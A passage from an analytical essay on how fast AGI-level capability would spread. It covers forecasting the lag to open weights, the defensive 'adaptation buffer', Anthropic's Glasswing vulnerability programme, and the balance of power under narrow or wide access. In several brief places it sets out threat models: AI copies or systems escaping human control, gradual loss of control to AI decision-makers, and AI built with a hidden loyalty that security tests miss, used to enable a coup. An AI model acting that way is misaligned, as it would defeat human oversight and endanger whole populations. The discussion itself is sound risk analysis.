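| Use of generative AI, early 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |

Dividing the last row by the share with internet access gives about 31 percent of people online in the North and 23 percent in the South. Connectivity may explain a large part of the gap, but not all of it. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* counts nearly four billion people who lack the basics needed to use AI. Downloadable models don't need a constant connection, but they do need power and a good computer. The graphics card that could run near-frontier models at home in 2025 cost up to $2,500, more than many people earn in a year.

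Language can exclude people who are online. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little written material for training AI, have lower adoption even after Microsoft adjusts for income and internet access. This obstacle can shrink quickly. The gap between English and Japanese scores on a general-knowledge test fell from 20 percentage points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 9 with GPT-4o. The share of people in Japan who use AI rose by about a third between early 2025 and early 2026. Microsoft attributes part of this growth to the models' better Japanese, although new national policies took effect at about the same time. An AGI that spoke every language well would remove most of the problem, but its developer would need enough text or speech in each language to train it.

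Price matters most for deep use. A $20 monthly subscription is 0.5 percent of a $4,000 monthly income but 10 percent of a $200 one. Providers usually limit how much work a free account can do. Anthropic's June report found that a conversation about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. One app-building conversation therefore takes about as much computation as 15 explanations.

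If chips are scarce when AGI arrives, its provider will have to ration computation, most likely by price. A bank in Singapore could keep a thousand agents running all day while a school in Lilongwe, Malawi, got a few answers before reaching its limit. Microsoft's count of users would not reflect this difference, because a banker and a teacher would each add one person.

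## Forecasting the time from first AGI to wide access

Two people who expect the same events can still give dates decades apart for the arrival of AGI, because one means the first system in a laboratory and the other means cheap copies at work everywhere. Steve Newman's *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?* (2023) discusses a paper that put the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 below 1 percent. That paper counted only human-level AI with robot bodies, available in large numbers for less than $25 an hour. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander gave a 75 percent chance of AGI by 2045, but he counted any AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. Some of the difference between the two forecasts is probably real disagreement, but nobody can tell how much until both sides forecast the same thing.

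### Five things to specify

*You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) recommends predictions that events could prove wrong, such as "an AI system will never beat a human at Go", rather than ones like "AIs can never reason". A testable forecast of how long AGI will take to spread has to specify the capability, the event that begins the period, the stage of access that ends it, the population that must have access and the price they pay.

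The release of Anthropic's Mythos models shows how much each choice matters. Every row after the first changes one element of the same question.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How long after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview could anyone with an account rent a similar model for general work? | 105 days |
| Different capability: the model's hacking skill | 241 days, from another developer |
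| Different starting event: the day vetted partners got access | 63 days |
| Different access stage: open weights | 253 days, from another developer |
| Different population: everyone, including people who are offline | No date yet, since about a third of people in the Global South lack internet access |
| Different price: a tenth of what Anthropic charged at launch | About 15 to 21 months, if prices fall five- to tenfold a year |

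Price could matter even more for AGI. Newman calls a human-level system a laboratory curiosity if it costs $1,000 an hour to run, and "profoundly transformative" if it costs $1 an hour. In 2023 he estimated that the cost of running AI of a given quality fell about tenfold every two years. At that rate, the cost would take six years to fall from $1,000 to $1 an hour. Gundlach and colleagues more recently measured falls of five- to tenfold a year, which would cut that to three to four years.

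Newman lists more than five things to specify, including how many copies the available chips can run, whether the system needs human help and whether it has a body. Which of these matter depends on the worry behind the question. A few expert-level copies in one laboratory might be enough to design a biological weapon, but changing the whole economy would take many millions. He therefore asks forecasters to map the rollout instead of giving a single date.

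### A simple model of the wait for open weights

Suppose that $n$ developers have each built an equivalent of the first AGI, and that each has the same constant chance $h$ of publishing its weights in any month. The chance that none of them publishes in a given month is $(1-h)^n$. When $h$ is small this is close to $1 - nh$, so the expected wait for the first release is about

$$E[T] \approx \frac{1}{nh}$$

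If $h$ is 4 percent, the public waits 25 months on average with one such developer and about five months with five. (The exact figure for five is 5.4 months, because two developers will sometimes publish in the same month.)

This model counts time only from when the developers have something to publish. If all five first need six months to catch up with the leader, the total is about 11 months, and adding a sixth developer shortens only the roughly five months after they catch up.

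A constant $h$ also means that the expected remaining wait stays the same as time passes. After two years without a release, the lone developer's expected release is still 25 months away. In practice, $h$ probably rises as a model ages and earns less, unless the developer is holding it back because it is dangerous.

### When a release may never happen

The formula assumes that someone eventually publishes. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that nobody ever does, and that the wait is otherwise exponential (the smooth version of a constant monthly chance) with a mean of 12 months. The probability of a release within $t$ months is then

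$$P(T \le t) = 0.8\left(1 - e^{-t/12}\right)$$

| Months since the first AGI | Chance of a release by then, if one is certain to come | Chance with a 20 percent risk of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 31% |
| 12 | 63% | 51% |
| 24 | 86% | 69% |
| 36 | 95% | 76% |
| 60 | 99% | 79% |

The median, the time by which a release is as likely as not, rises only from 8.3 months to 11.8. The 90th percentile, previously about 28 months, no longer exists because the probability of release never gets above 80 percent.

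An average is not useful here because it depends almost entirely on an arbitrary choice of how long a wait to assign to the cases where nobody publishes. If those waits count as infinite, the average is infinite. If they count as 50 years, the average is about 11 years, and if they count as 100 years, it is about 21. Leaving those cases out gives an average of 12 months but ignores the risk that a planner may care about most.

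A forecast is better stated as the probability of a release by each of several dates. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks some people for the year by which a milestone has a given chance of happening, and others for the chance that it happens by a given year. Only the second question always has an answer when the event might never happen.

In this version of the model, the chance that there will never be a release rises as time passes without one. It starts at 20 percent and reaches about 40 percent after one year and 65 percent after two.

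### Developers don't decide independently

The model treats developers' decisions as independent, but one event can change all of them. State of AI, an investor-run website, argues that release policy has become part of foreign policy. A government might encourage every developer it can influence to publish its models if it wants the world to build on them, or forbid them all from doing so if it is frightened.

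Suppose five developers each still have an average monthly chance of release of 4 percent, but the chance depends on a political climate they all share. The climate is equally likely to be permissive, making $h$ 7.5 percent for all of them, or restrictive, making it 0.5 percent. The expected wait is 2.7 months in the first case and 40 in the second, for an average of about 21 months instead of five. The chance that two years pass without a release rises from under 1 percent to about 27 percent.

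Counting developers can therefore overstate how likely the capability is to spread. Five companies under one government may behave more like one company, and so be less independent of each other than two companies under rival governments.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Some of the uncertainty is measurement error. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, with 60 percent of it based on private questions or answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap to the leader grew from three points to 12, although the leading models had not changed. For models whose weights were already out, the gap on the new version was 26 points. Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that treating the gap as one number hides which capabilities the open models match.

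Better tests would reduce this error, but only for abilities that people already know how to test. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes how OpenAI's o1 made the previous generation of tests too easy and reset the measured gap. The first AGI might do the same.

Uncertainty about internal progress is harder to reduce because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may first reach a given score with private models. The public waits longer when the leader keeps its models private, and a follower that does so is closer to the leader than it looks. Developers could remove much of this uncertainty by disclosing when they first used each system.

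Policy is uncertain because people haven't made the decisions yet. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the United States tightened its rules to keep Chinese companies from using data centres abroad, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). That should put Chinese developers further behind. But according to a report cited on the same page, chips not approved for export to China had already turned up in at least two Chinese data centres, so the effect may be smaller than it would be if everyone followed the rules.

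Finally, there are breaks with the past, for which recent lags are a poor guide. Most could push in either direction.

| Event | How it could shorten the lag | How it could lengthen the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research | Followers' own systems speed up their work before they reach AGI | The leader keeps its chips for research and stops selling access |
| War | Governments fund crash programmes, steal weights or share them with allies | Fighting damages chip factories, and governments classify the work |
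| Major accident | Governments give defenders access early | Governments ban open weights, and developers hold models back |

Alexander expects governments to ban open-source AI after the first "warning shot", if high costs haven't already ended it. A warning shot is a disaster or near-disaster that frightens people about AI as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 frightened them about terrorism. He gives a 50 percent chance that one happens before AI becomes unstoppable. If he is right, a 20 percent chance of "never" might be too low for open weights. But a ban might come too late or not cover developers abroad.

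### What forecasters have predicted

Alexander's June 2026 post gives the most useful published numbers, because it forecasts the arrival of AGI and its spread separately. He puts the chance of AGI at 25 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2034. His "diffusion gap" is the time between the first AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and the date when AI actually does at least half of them. He gives a 25 percent chance that this gap is shorter than three years and a 50 percent chance that it is shorter than ten.

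The ten-year figure is a rough estimate. Alexander starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years after becoming invaluable for most jobs to be used in most of them, and shortens that period because AI has so far spread faster. An AGI that could organise its own adoption would shorten the gap further. His main reason for expecting a longer gap is regulation, though he notes that it delayed even the driverless-taxi company Waymo by only about five years.

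His gap includes the time it takes to release AGI, but it ends with use, so we can infer little from it about when people will have access.

If Alexander's forecasts for the arrival of AGI and for the gap before wide access were independent, the chance of AGI by 2027 followed by a gap of less than three years would be $0.25 \times 0.25$, or about 6 percent. But the same fast progress could cause both an early AGI and a short gap. If the scenarios with the earliest AGI were exactly those with the shortest gaps, the chance would be 25 percent. Alexander also gives even odds that AI clearly smarter than the top human experts in most fields will follow AGI within four years, so in most of his scenarios a more capable AI arrives before the first AGI has finished spreading. He declines to give a 75 percent figure for the gap because other changes would by then have made the idea obsolete.

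Surveys cover far more people, but their questions are mostly about feasibility. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than people. VentureBeat reported that respondents gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Participants who were instead asked when machines could take over every occupation gave much later dates, although the two milestones sound alike. Neither question was about use, since a single machine would be enough to meet either milestone.

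The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects AI to assist with 18 percent of work hours in the United States by 2030, according to Gizmodo. The institute reported in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* that both the experts and a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026.

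The closest forecasts of access come from prediction markets. One question on the play-money site Manifold, *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release to it being reproduced*, concerns how far open models will be behind closed ones in 2027. Traders put the average delay at 9.3 months but gave only a 50 percent chance of more than six. A small chance of very long delays raises the average, including a 6 percent chance of more than two years. Hardly anyone has traded on the question, so these numbers are weak evidence. The question also measures the delay only from when a closed model reaches a broad audience, so it would not cover an AGI that its developer never sold.

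Questions about how far open models trail closed ones can sound similar but have different answers. FutureSearch (2026) considers whether an open-weight model will be alone at the top of a major leaderboard on at least a quarter of the days in 2027. If open models always stayed exactly four months behind, the answer would be no every year, even though the public would get each advance after four months. Another Manifold question, *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond be at most 7%?*, has the opposite flaw. When it was written, the best closed model scored 59.4 percent and the best open one 51.1. Once the best models score in the nineties, the gap can fall below seven points simply because they have little room left to improve.

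### How much trust these forecasts deserve

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
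| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now | None so far |

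Forecasts of AI's abilities were off by much more than forecasts of its sales and use. Researchers' forecast for the mathematics problem was nearly three decades too late, while the revenue forecast was about five months too late. These errors are a reason to expect AGI earlier than the surveys suggest, but a weaker reason to shorten Alexander's diffusion gap.

These rows are also less independent than they look. Todd attributes many of his own misses to one uncertainty, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. A forecaster who got that wrong would have missed on several tests at once. If progress slowed, the same people could all be too optimistic. This may have happened before. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 review of 64 AI questions that found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected progress too soon.

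Bold public claims have done worse. Of the five that had come due by September 2026 in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), only the prediction of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses included the claims that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site features the loudest predictions, so it will tend to include exaggerated ones. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months will take six to 18 months.

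AI spread through the market faster than the aggressive *AI 2027* scenario predicted, although the models improved more slowly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. The scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

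None of this directly tests forecasts of the lag, which is a difference between two developers. If both improve faster than expected, the lag may not change. The few forecasts of the lag that can be checked have been wrong in both directions. In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted "far more divergence" between closed and open models. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” …* judged that this forecast was "not holding up well". In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extrapolated the shrinking gap on one index to zero. On the projected date, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind. Dborin had doubted the extrapolation himself, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months. Open models had caught up a great deal in coding but fallen slightly further behind in most other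 things.

Better forecasting methods may not help much yet. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. "If someone builds AGI, how long until others have it?" is a conditional question, and nobody can score the answers until someone builds AGI.

People are also overconfident in their forecasts. Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges they were 90 percent confident would contain the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right. The estimate of 5 to 14 months until the public can download an equivalent model is based on models released between 2024 and 2026, before any of the breaks in the table above. For AGI, it is safer to give that range about an even chance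 of being right.

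## Using the delay to prepare defences

Society can use the months before a dangerous capability becomes widely available to prepare for it. Software companies can repair their code, hospitals can practise working without computers, and governments can stockpile masks. Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It begins when people can clearly foresee the capability and ends when almost anyone can obtain it. She argued in 2025 that governments should focus on using these buffers well, because trying to stop dangerous AI from ever spreading would fail and would greatly reduce people's freedom.

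### Why permanent denial gets harder

Many people who work on AI safety reason roughly like this. AI is getting better at programming and science, so it could soon help people attack power grids or make biological weapons. Some people would try, society can't yet reliably stop them, and one success might kill millions. Toner agrees so far. But many of these people conclude that the only solution is to stop such models from spreading, and there she disagrees. Her argument has five steps:

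1. The danger comes from a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox.
2. Once one developer has reached that level, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly.
3. More people can therefore reach it each year, with less equipment, and a government that wants to stop them all has to watch more people and more machines.
4. Permanent denial would become steadily more intrusive and less effective.
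5. But there is a delay before the capability spreads, and during it people know what is coming and can prepare.

Falling training costs support the second step. In the earlier example, a model cost $1 billion to train at first, and an equivalent cost $10,000 about 5.4 years later. A government that began by inspecting a few companies might eventually have to inspect anyone with $10,000 to spend.

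Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which, unlike in ours, a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could guard a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to check everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

The third step would be weaker if hardware requirements stopped falling. If a capability always needed a trillion-parameter model, governments could monitor data centres instead of laptops, but they would still have to make every hosting company in the world vet its customers.

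Toner calls the most advanced AI at any given time a frontier target, and a set level of ability a fixed-capability target. Limits on chip exports can hold back a country that wants to train the world's best model, since that may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. But they can't stop terrorists from putting eight chips in a basement, which may be enough to run an older model with dangerous skills.

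Some people reply that having the most advanced AI matters for terrorism too, because defenders with the newest AI can beat attackers with an older one. Daniel Kokotajlo used a version of this argument to defend *AI 2027*. Toner thinks this approach will work in some cases, and sees it as one way to use the buffer. Someone still has to use the newest AI to build working defences before the attackers catch up.

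### The case for nonproliferation

Toner was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI. By Toner's account, they propose keeping AI that could cause a catastrophe away from malicious people by tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of dangerous models, and building in safeguards that stop a model from helping with attacks.

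There is a good case for these measures. Nobody can undo an attack that kills millions, so a policy that holds for ten years and then fails may still be worthwhile. Terrorists are also much weaker than the companies and states that want advanced AI, and they have no chip factories. The three measures reinforce one another, since an attacker who downloads or steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, but can do little with the weights without chips. Preparation could fail too. Nobody knows whether every water company can secure its computers in a year, or whether biologists can find a defence against every engineered virus.

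However, one developer outside the system can defeat all three measures by publishing its model's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A nonproliferation policy would have needed China's agreement to prevent that release, and would need the agreement of every country that later has a capable developer.

In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Toner supports keeping new frontier models private for a while, and she likes several proposals from Hendrycks and his co-authors as ways to influence who can build the most advanced systems. She also criticises supporters of open models who show that permanent control won't work and then stop, as if that removed the danger. When she presses other advocates of nonproliferation, many say they want a delay of a year or two, which she also wants. They still disagree mainly about what governments should do once the delay ends.

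### Three places to stop the harm

Bernardi and colleagues sort preparations by where they interrupt the path from a widely available capability to the damage it causes. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy reduces the damage if the attempt succeeds. Some of their examples are below.

| Threat | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
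|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a power grid | International agreements to trace and prosecute attackers | AI that finds and repairs flaws in the software | Backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting the grid |
| Election manipulation | Criminal penalties, and checks that accounts belong to real people | Tools that detect AI-made content | Public investigations and, in extreme cases, a new vote |
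| Gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers | Limits on automation in high-stakes fields | Human approval and rigorous audits | Removal of the AI from the role |

None of these measures requires restricting access to the AI, which is an advantage when the same knowledge has good uses. For example, blocking a model from answering questions about viruses also denies those answers to medical students.

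Society has to keep choosing new measures as AI changes, so Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as its capacity to carry out a three-step cycle. People first identify and assess a risk, then find and compare responses, and finally put the best ones into practice and measure whether they work. The results feed into the next assessment.

The last step can be very slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely known. Sometimes action is slow because the public doesn't know about a danger, because no institution has the money or authority to act, or because countries have to act together.

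### How long the buffer has to be

Suppose people get a clear warning at time $t_0$ and the dangerous capability becomes widely available at time $t_1$. Preparation succeeds if

$$t_1 - t_0 > F + B + D$$

where $F$ is the time needed to find a defence, $B$ is the time needed to build it and $D$ is the time needed to distribute it to the people who need it. The steps can overlap, which shortens the total. Partial success also counts, although if 80 percent of hospitals are ready by the deadline, attackers can look for the other 20 percent.

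Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by having developers delay the wide release of a capability and having researchers forecast it earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work. Secrecy can shorten the buffer. If a developer hid its AGI for six months, defenders would lose six months of warning unless they had foreseen the danger some other way.

### Software repair against the clock

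Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 29 September an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could also build complete attacks on its own. Defenders therefore had at most 175 days between the public warning and the arrival of a similarly skilled model that anyone could download. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had forecast that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, but the first open-weight one arrived in less than four months.

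A flaw stays dangerous until the software's owner writes a repair, called a patch, and users install it. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. That average comes from early in the project, so it probably leaves out the slowest repairs. Installation takes much longer. The credit-rating firm Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days for others, according to Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026). The data were from February 2026, and organisations may have become faster since.

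Two weeks plus 107 days makes roughly 121 days, though an average and a median don't strictly add up. This suggests that somebody had to find, check and report a flaw within about 54 days of the announcement, or by the end of May, for half of the affected systems to be safe when GLM-5.3 arrived. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws in open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse), and maintainers had patched 75.

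Publishing a patch starts another race, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that AI can turn published security fixes into working attacks before users receive the update. Most flaws are never attacked, but in the third quarter of 2026, 71% of vulnerability exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). That is too soon for organisations that take three months to install a patch.

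The buffer for individual flaws is shrinking for another reason. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's owner privately and traditionally publish the details after 90 days. From January 2027 Anthropic will wait only 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so keeping it private for three months no longer protects users as well as it did. The shorter deadlines put more pressure on maintainers, but Anthropic will make exceptions for software that nobody can update quickly, such as systems that run critical infrastructure.

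### What Project Glasswing achieved

Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations. In June Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so the programme reached only a tiny fraction of them directly. Many others benefited indirectly because they use the partners' software.

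Anthropic and its first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Several partners reported a similar increase, though the free computing probably explains part of it.

Anthropic publishes detailed figures only for open-source software. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for the year to 2 November, covering all its models.

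| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them, across 680 projects. They will eventually fix a larger share, because many of the reports were only weeks old. But fewer users are safe than the figure suggests, since Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the repair is released, whether or not anyone has installed it.

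The models find flaws much faster than people can check them. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the total at more than 29,000 flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November the models had found almost 9,000 more, while the outside firms had reviewed only a few hundred. In May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

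Critics think the project has achieved much less than Anthropic suggests. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders needed to check its claims (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. This count is separate from the 629 patches, and Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally. VulnCheck, which sells security data, also traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed them in time.

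The reports' quality depends on whether a person has checked them. The outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed. But Anthropic also sends unreviewed findings to maintainers who ask for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, rejected 19 of the first 34 he published, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to decide on nine, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Curl is unusually well checked, so reports to other projects may contain more real flaws, but each false alarm uses up a maintainer's time.

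Companies that own their code can fix flaws faster than volunteers. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's commercial scanning tool used Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November with help from stronger models. A shortage of people to make repairs seems to have limited Glasswing more than the capability of its models did.

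### Access without staff, tools or distribution

Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon proposed a scheme like Glasswing in 2025. They call the general strategy differential access: shaping who gets AI with hacking skills so that defenders gain more than attackers. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), they warned that just giving defenders a login would waste most of the head start. A small water company may have no security engineer, run machinery it can't switch off and use software that a bad update could break. In 2024, one faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world, so such a company has good reason to test every patch before installing it.

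They recommend a government-backed effort modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for developing and distributing Covid-19 vaccines. Officials would first decide which defenders need help most urgently, because many others depend on them or because their failure would do the most damage. Engineers would then turn the models into tools for particular workplaces and test them on simulated equipment. One US programme is already spending more than $40 million on automated repair tools for hospitals. Finally, the government would pay for engineers to work inside organisations that can't afford their own.

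In a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, only 15 percent installed patches at least monthly, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* by IAPS, a US policy institute. IAPS also pointed out that Glasswing's first partners seemed to include none of the major manufacturers of industrial control systems. Anthropic started a separate programme with 11 firms for defenders of industrial systems in October (Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*), when GLM-5.3 was already available.

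Ee and Kraprayoon's plan would take time to carry out. Training skilled staff can take years, and a government programme might need most of a six-month buffer just to hire people. Most of the plan would have to be in place before the warning comes for it to be useful against the next capability.

### Preparing for engineered pandemics

The warning about biological weapons came earlier. When Toner wrote, OpenAI had already reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and she concluded that the buffer had begun. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use such weapons. Adler (2025), who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* that he expected other developers to follow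 soon, because Anthropic had no secret technique.

By early 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 had roughly the same general ability as GPT-5, which is newer than Opus 4. If it was also as capable in biology, the buffer lasted about a year or less. General test scores can't confirm this, because a developer may have left dangerous material out of the training data.

However, an attacker would need more than a model's advice. Adler acknowledges that few people want to cause mass harm and that laboratory materials may be harder to get than knowledge, although he wouldn't rely on either. Keeping those materials scarce could delay an attack long after the model is public. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, along with better disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines that work against many pathogens. She isn't a biosecurity expert and offers these only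 as a sketch.

Some of these measures fit into a short buffer much better than others. A government can buy masks without knowing which pathogen is coming, and it can require DNA companies to check their customers. But a universal flu vaccine needs research that nobody can schedule, so $F$ alone might be longer than the whole buffer.

Even a long buffer can be wasted. Ee and Kraprayoon give the example of China, which eliminated Covid-19 within its borders after its first lockdowns and let people travel freely inside the country for the next two years. Its vaccines were less potent than the mRNA vaccines used in the West, and many vulnerable elderly people didn't take them. When the government ended its "zero Covid" policy, a devastating wave of deaths followed. China had found and built a defence but hadn't distributed it to enough of the people who most needed it.

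### When preparation may not be enough

Several threats could arrive at once. If a new dangerous capability appeared every three months and each defence took a year to build, four programmes would be running at any time, competing for the same engineers and officials. AGI could be worse, because one system might bring new dangers in hacking, biology and persuasion on the same day. It could also help design the defences, but factories would still have to make the equipment and people would have to install it. If such threats came within a few years, together with economic and political turmoil, Toner doesn't "particularly like our chances". She also warns that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which might leave no buffer at all.

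In some fields, attack may be inherently easier than defence. Software is easier to defend than the human body, because its owner can use AI to find flaws before the next version comes out and can send one repair to every user, while the immune system can't be updated this way. If no adequate defence exists, no delay is long enough, and the case for restricting access becomes much stronger. Restriction may then be justified even if it only works for a few years. Society can also try to limit the damage by controlling the materials needed for an attack and detecting outbreaks early.

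Restrictions can keep the best tools from defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic donated only $4 million to open-source security organisations, a small fraction of the credits it offered Glasswing participants, and IAPS notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6. The US government's order in June also took Mythos 5 away from defenders for at least two weeks. Defenders without the newest model can still use a weaker public one, as the customers who patched 2,100 flaws did, but they will miss flaws that only the newest model can find. Managed access therefore helps most if the developer keeps adding defenders during the buffer, starting with those whose failure would hurt the most people.

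Toner says that her argument does not cover loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes. Societies have often adapted to tools that criminals misuse, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. They may also have less time to prepare, because a terrorist has to wait for a capability to spread, while a system could escape its developer's control during internal use, before any rival has an equivalent. Bernardi and colleagues' safeguards against AI decision-makers, such as audits and human approval, address a slower danger, in which institutions hand over decisions gradually and still have time to change course.

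## Who gains power and who is exposed to harm

Delaying the spread of AGI gives defenders more time, but it also leaves AGI in fewer hands for longer. People tend to favour narrow access if they mainly fear terrorists and wide access if they mainly fear tyrants. Three hypothetical worlds help compare these dangers. In each, the same AGI appears on the same day and costs the same to run, but it spreads at a different speed.

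| | One developer keeps AGI for ten years | A dozen governments and firms have it within a year | Anyone can download it within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can coerce whom | The developer, or whoever controls it, can coerce almost everyone else | Holders can coerce countries and firms without AGI, and can threaten one another | Criminals can threaten people and small organisations, while owners of data centres remain far stronger |
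| Who can check abuse | Staff, courts and the government, if they can see what the developer is doing | Rival holders, and each country's own courts and voters | Anyone can study the system and use it for defence, but nobody can withdraw it |
| Most likely disasters | A coup, or a serious flaw that no outsider is able to spot | A war, or an accident caused by rushing | Terrorism, mass fraud, or copies that escape human control |

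In the ten-year world, a lot depends on whether and when the government intervenes. A company has no army, so officials who learned about the AGI early could inspect it or take control of it. But if they took control, one leader might command the army, the police and the only AGI. Intervening would also get harder every year, because the AGI might start out in a research department and end up running the tax office, the electricity grid and the army's drones.

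A dozen holders of AGI could deter one another from attacks abroad. If one shut down another country's hospitals, the others could trace the attack and retaliate. They would have much less reason to act if a government used it against its own citizens.

If anyone can download the AGI, a village doctor, a dissident and a criminal gang can all run the same model. They won't be equally powerful, because someone with enough chips for one copy would face companies and states running a hundred thousand. Free downloads therefore spread expertise much more evenly than power. Running more copies helps a government get more work done than a gang, but the gang may need only one of its attacks to succeed.

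### The case against narrow access

Anyone who wanted to seize a country has so far needed a lot of help. In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could change this. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A coup needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse, leak the plan or change sides.
2. AI could do their work.
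3. Its makers could build it to obey one person, either openly or through a hidden loyalty that security tests miss.
4. While a small group has the only such system, nobody else can match its hacking, persuasion, planning or weapons design.
5. A few people, or even one, could therefore take over a state, including an established democracy.

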